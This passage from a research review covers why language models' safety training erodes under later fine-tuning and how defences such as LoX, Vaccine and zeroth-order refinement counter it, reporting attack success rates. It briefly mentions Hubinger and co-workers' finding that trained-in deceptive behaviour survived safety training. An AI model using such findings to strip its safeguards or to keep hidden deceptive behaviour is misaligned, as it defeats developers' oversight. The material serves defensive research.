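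Their experiments support other parts of the theory. The curvature for safety data was concentrated in a few directions, and they calculated how far each fine-tuning run had moved the weights along those directions. When all the weights could change, the more damaging data sets mostly caused more of this movement, with one clear exception. With LoRA, there was no clear relationship. Because the calculation uses the weights at the end of training, it does not show whether the path bent toward those directions or pointed along them from the beginning. The main experiments also did not test whether damage grows with the fourth power of time.

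### The pull of the pretraining data

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead explains fragile safety by the amount of data behind each behaviour. It treats a model as a program that compresses its training data, since a model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it. A program of limited size compresses best by fitting the largest data set most closely.

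Suppose that developers add a small new data set to a model's pretraining data and safety data. The model then fits both of the older sets less well. Ji and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the fit to the safety data worsens faster by a factor roughly proportional to

(size of the pretraining data) / (size of the safety data).

*Language Models Resist Alignment* argues that if a model has 10,000 times as much pretraining data as safety data, further fine-tuning worsens its fit to the safety data on the order of 10,000 times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data. The paper compares the two data sets to springs joined end to end, which are under the same force but stretch by different amounts if one is stiffer. It calls a model's tendency to return to its pretrained behaviour "elasticity", and reports that this tendency was stronger in larger models and in models with more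 pretraining data.

The theorem requires the new data set to be much smaller than the safety data, which must be much smaller than the pretraining data. It also assumes that the data sets are separate, that a few responses in each are very common while most are rare, and that the model perfectly learns the beginnings of responses, up to a length that depends on the model's size.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem assumes the model learns all its data together. Suppose a request is equally common in the pretraining data and the safety data, and is refused 1% of the time in the first and 100% of the time in the second. A model that learned both sets together, with 10,000 times as much pretraining data as safety data, would refuse about 1.01% of the time. Real safety training has a much larger effect because it comes after pretraining. Later fine-tuning has the same advantage over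 safety training, and the theorem leaves this out.

Bach and colleagues' 2026 study gives some evidence that fine-tuning moves safety-trained models back towards their pretrained versions. They compared the predictions of fine-tuned models with those of the pretrained and safety-trained versions, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. In one test, after fine-tuning on the 20% of Dolly examples that produced the largest gradients, Qwen-2.5-7B had a divergence of 0.14 from its pretrained version and 0.25 from its safety-trained version. With examples that produced medium gradients, the figures were 0.18 and 0.17. Llama-3.1-8B also ended closer to its pretrained version with the large-gradient examples than with the medium-gradient ones (0.51 compared with 0.68), but it stayed much closer to its safety-trained version (0.14 with the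 large-gradient examples).

Elasticity predicts this result, but answer length could also explain it. Many of the large-gradient examples had very short answers, while the safety-trained models tended to give long ones. Training on short answers may have made the models resemble their pretrained versions in style, without any general pull towards the pretraining data.

### Evidence that safety can last

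Safety training produces some durability. Bach and colleagues describe a 2024 finding by ShengYun Peng and co-workers that safety-trained models lie in a "safety basin", a region of weight space where random changes leave safety largely intact. Bach and colleagues measured these basins by moving a model's weights in 100 random directions and averaging how far the attack success rate stayed below 100%. The average margin was 78.5 points for Qwen-2.5-7B and 67.7 for Llama-3.1-8B. Fine-tuning on 3,000 random examples from the Dolly dataset reduced these margins to 57.0 and 52.8.

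Peng and co-workers also found that safety collapses abruptly past the edge of a basin. The safety of Liu and colleagues' model declined gradually as the noise increased, perhaps because the noise was never strong enough to push the model past an edge. Either way, a wide basin protects a model more reliably from random changes than from fine-tuning, which can keep moving the model in one direction until it reaches the edge.

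More safety data often makes safety more durable. In *LoX*, Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-2-7B different amounts of safety training and then fine-tuned it on mathematics problems. The attack success rate afterwards was 33% with 22,500 safety examples and 15% with 65,600. In a second set of tests, the rates were 47% and 11% after the mathematics problems, and 69% and 32% after general instructions. But when the later data were designed to undermine safety indirectly, the model with more safety training did worse, at 84% compared with 69%. A Mistral model with more safety training also did worse after the mathematics problems, at 22% compared with 12%, but better in the other two tests. More safety data helped in four of the six comparisons in the second set.

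The variety of the safety data also seems to matter. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derived a formula for how strongly a model's own predictions pull it back from a trained behaviour. In the simplest version, the pull away from safety is proportional to

p × (sum of aᵢ²) − q × (sum of bᵢ²),

where p and q are the probabilities of a safe and an unsafe response. The aᵢ are the probabilities of each possible next word when the response will be safe, and the bᵢ are the same for an unsafe one. Suppose that the model is safe 90% of the time and that unsafe responses have ten equally likely openings. If every refusal opens with the same word, the pull is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.89. If refusals also have ten equally likely openings, it is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.08, about a eleventh as strong.

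This version assumes that training on one word does not affect the others. The full theory allows such effects but assumes they stay fairly stable during fine-tuning. To test the prediction, Huang and colleagues used four sets of safety data, ranging from refusals on a fixed template to refusals in many styles. In both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, narrower safety data led to a faster loss of safety from the same starting level, whether the later data were unsafe or merely unrelated to safety.

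### Unwanted behaviour can also last

If a small amount of later training could erase any trained behaviour, developers could remove unwanted behaviour as easily as fine-tuning removes safety. Some results suggest this is possible. Huang and colleagues trained models on data that made them misbehave broadly, then on harmless data, and the misbehaviour fell sharply within a few steps. Safety is therefore not the only trained behaviour that is easy to reverse.

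However, the earlier training still affected the models. Huang and colleagues trained models towards a behaviour, reversed it until the models scored about the same as before, and then repeated the first training. The longer the first training had lasted, the faster the models relearned the behaviour. This held for safety, misbehaviour and the positive or negative tone of film reviews. Elasticity alone does not explain this, because models that had returned to the same score still relearned at different speeds. A model that has stopped misbehaving may be only a few training steps from misbehaving again.

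In 2024 Evan Hubinger and co-workers reported that deceptive behaviour they had trained into language models could persist through safety training. So how long a behaviour lasts depends on how it was trained and on the data used in later training, not just on whether it came from pretraining or a later stage.

### Training with disturbed weights

Developers can also make durability part of the objective. Liu and colleagues did this with zeroth-order refinement, a short stage that follows ordinary safety training. At each step, the method draws a random direction v and measures the loss f a short distance β along it on both sides of the current weights θ. It then estimates the gradient as

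[f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / (2β) × v.

On average, this is the gradient of the loss over randomly disturbed copies of the model. Weights that tolerate noise therefore score better, as in the evolution strategies that produced robust walking networks. The researchers concentrated the refinement on the layers where noise and rounding harmed safety most. The table gives the attack success rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, measured with HarmBench's classifier.

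| Disturbance | Original model | After 100 more steps of ordinary safety training | After zeroth-order refinement as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 6.7% | 7.0% |
| 4-bit weights | 21.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% |
| 4-bit weights and activations | 25.7% | 14.7% | 12.3% |
| Strongest weight noise | 16.7% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| Moderate activation noise | 20.3% | 15.3% | 13.7% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary safety training, which reduced the harm caused by 4-bit weights from 10.3 percentage points to 2.3 even though it did not aim at durability. The refinement usually lowered the rates by another point or two. Some of that may be chance, since a version of the method that treated all layers alike did better with 4-bit weights, at 6.7%. But ten steps of refinement reduced the average rate under disturbance more than ten further steps of ordinary training did.

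The refinement added only about 13% to training time and barely changed general ability. It also helped against noise in the activations, which it did not simulate. Liu and colleagues did not include later fine-tuning in their main experiments, so these results don't show whether the refinement protects against it.

Vaccine, a 2024 method by Tiansheng Huang and co-workers, disturbs the model's internal signals rather than its weights during safety training, to protect the model from later fine-tuning. In Bach and colleagues' 2025 comparison, it reduced unsafe responses after fine-tuning on Dolly from 25.5% to 21.3% in Llama-3.1 8B, and by about five percentage points in each of the other two models. It also slightly widened the range of random weight changes under which Qwen 2.5 7B stayed safe. After fine-tuning on Dolly, Llama-3.1 8B solved 39.5% of mathematics problems with Vaccine and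 72.4% without it, whereas Qwen did better with it.

### Enlarging the change that safety training made

Low-rank extrapolation, or LoX, needs no further training. Perin and colleagues compare a model's weights before and after safety training and enlarge the main part of the difference. For each table of weights W, the new values are

W before safety training + ΔW + α × (the part of ΔW in its k strongest directions),

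where ΔW is the change that safety training made. With their usual settings of α = 1.25 and k = 6, the change in the six strongest directions becomes 2.25 times as large as before. The method makes no assumptions about the later fine-tuning and does not require any control over it.

The table compares LoX with a simpler defence, which mixes some safety examples into the fine-tuning data. It gives the attack success rate against Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning.

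| Fine-tuning data | No defence | LoX | Safety examples mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| General instructions (Dolly) | 52% | 7% | 0% |
| General instructions (Alpaca) | 32% | 9% | 4% |
| Data that undermine safety indirectly | 84% | 42% | 14% |
| Openly harmful examples | 63% | 9% | 57% |

The simpler defence did as well or better in four of the five cases, but it works only if whoever fine-tunes the model cooperates. LoX did far better against openly harmful examples. It also had little effect on how well the model learned mathematics, as the model solved 36.5% of the problems with LoX and 37.1% without it.

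The gains were less consistent in other models. For a Llama-2-7B model trained on only 22,500 safety examples, the attack success rate after training on the indirectly harmful data was 81% with LoX and 69% without it. In Mistral models, LoX reduced the rate after training on general instructions by only three percentage points. One of these models also produced nonsense at the usual α, so a smaller value was necessary. LoX gave no benefit at the highest learning rate tested on the mathematics problems.

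Perin and colleagues think LoX works because it moves the model away from the edge of the safe region and into a flatter area. Their maps of the attack success rate fit this explanation, but they cover only two directions, one of which is the direction LoX moves the weights. The maps therefore give little evidence of how wide the region is in other directions.

### Protecting safety during or after fine-tuning

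A company that fine-tunes a model for its own use can also change its fine-tuning method. Bach and colleagues' 2026 method trains only on the examples in each batch whose gradients are closest to the median size. It reduced the attack success rate over four successive tasks from 36.7% to 10.2% in Qwen2.5-7B, from 44.2% to 18.3% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 16.6% to 6.0% in Qwen3-4B. Part of the gain comes from training on fewer examples, since selecting examples at random reduced the rates to 31.1%, 31.9% and 11.8%, respectively.

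The models' average performance on the new tasks was about the same or better, but calculating the gradients added 51% to the computation. The benefit extended to a more varied set of attacks, whose success rate against the Llama model fell from 27.8% to 5.0%. Limiting the size of the gradients without leaving out any examples helped much less, so the choice of examples seems to matter more than the size of each step.

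Another approach is to freeze the weights that matter most for safety. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, show that this works poorly with the weights in their original form. They fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B and scored its unsafe behaviour under four kinds of attack, where lower is safer. The average score was 53.8 with no weights frozen, 34.0 with 10% frozen and 18.4 with half frozen.

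A safety behaviour may depend on combinations of weights. If it depends on the sum of two weights, freezing one still lets the other change the sum. If the model instead stores the sum and the difference as its two adjustable numbers, freezing the sum protects safety completely and leaves the difference free for the new task. Kim and colleagues change the coordinates of whole layers in this way, using the model's internal signals when it refuses harmful requests. With 10% of the new coordinates frozen, the score was 14.7, better than with half of the original weights frozen. The method needs safety examples and control over the fine-tuning, so it cannot stop someone who wants to remove the safety behaviour.

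Bach and colleagues' 2025 method restores safety after fine-tuning. It raises the loss on harmful text, which makes the model less likely to produce such text, while trying to keep the loss on the new task from rising by more than 0.1. The change in the weights is approximately

H⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on harmful text),

where H describes the curvature of the loss on the new task. If two directions would be equally effective against harmful text but one has a hundred times the curvature, the method moves a hundred times as far in the other one. It therefore changes the model mostly where the new task is least sensitive.

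Unsafe responses fell from 25.5% to 3.0% in Llama-3.1 8B, from 24.7% to 1.5% in Qwen 2.5 7B and from 21.4% to zero in Llama-2 7B. The loss on the new task rose slightly, by 0.1 to 0.2. The restored Qwen model was also more robust to random weight changes, with an average safety margin of 56.1 points, compared with 21.1 after ordinary fine-tuning. The restored Llama-3.1 model was only partly protected against an attack designed to bypass refusals. The attack succeeded 63% of the time against it, compared with 78% after ordinary fine-tuning and 47% against the original model. The study did not test whether the restored behaviour survives another round of fine-tuning.

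Bach and colleagues argue that safety can be restored because fine-tuning leaves its underlying mechanisms intact. Their evidence is that each model's losses on a range of harmful texts before fine-tuning correlated highly with its losses on the same texts afterwards, with coefficients of 0.77 to 0.995. But the coefficient was 0.99 even for Llama-2 7B, whose rate of unsafe responses had risen from zero to 21.4%. The correlation may mostly reflect that some texts are harder than others for any model to predict.

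### Changing the pretraining data

If elasticity is the main cause of fragile safety, the most direct remedy is to change the pretrained behaviour that the model returns to. Developers could remove dangerous material from the pretraining data or add many more examples of safe conduct. A model that drifted back towards its pretrained behaviour would then still be fairly safe. The protection should be similar for any later change that only brings out what the model learned in pretraining, but weaker against fine-tuning that supplies the missing material.

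This would take a lot of computation, because pretraining requires far more than safety training does, and removing dangerous material may also remove knowledge with legitimate uses. Ji and colleagues' theorem compares how fast the fit to two data sets worsens. It does not predict the size of the benefit, because a small change in fit could mean a large or a small change in behaviour.

### Comparison with the biological hypotheses

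Zeroth-order refinement is the closest counterpart of the adaptive hypothesis, because the training itself favours weights that tolerate change. It is not a case of survival of the flattest, because models do not compete with each other. Vaccine's mechanism resembles the congruent hypothesis, because disturbing a model's signals gave some protection against changes to its weights. The resemblance is incomplete because Vaccine's designers chose those disturbances to protect against fine-tuning.

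LoX has more in common with Haldane's surplus enzyme. It gives the model a larger safety change than it needs under normal conditions, so later training can undo part of that change without making the behaviour fail. Its designers wanted durability, but no step of the calculation measures durability.

The durability that safety behaviour has after ordinary safety training is the closest equivalent to intrinsic robustness. As in biology, it is hard to judge whether that durability is high or low without a reference state. Huang and colleagues' results suggest comparing safety with other behaviours that a model learned in a similar way. In their experiments, those behaviours were also easy to reverse.

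Perin and colleagues compared two versions of Llama-2-7B, one with LoX and one without. Before fine-tuning, both had similarly low attack success rates. After the same fine-tuning on Dolly, the rate was 7% with LoX and 52% without it. Equally safe settings of the weights can therefore differ greatly in durability, much as Ciliberti and co-workers' gene networks with the same function differed in robustness. Ordinary safety training had reached one of the less durable settings, although a more durable one was available with little downside.
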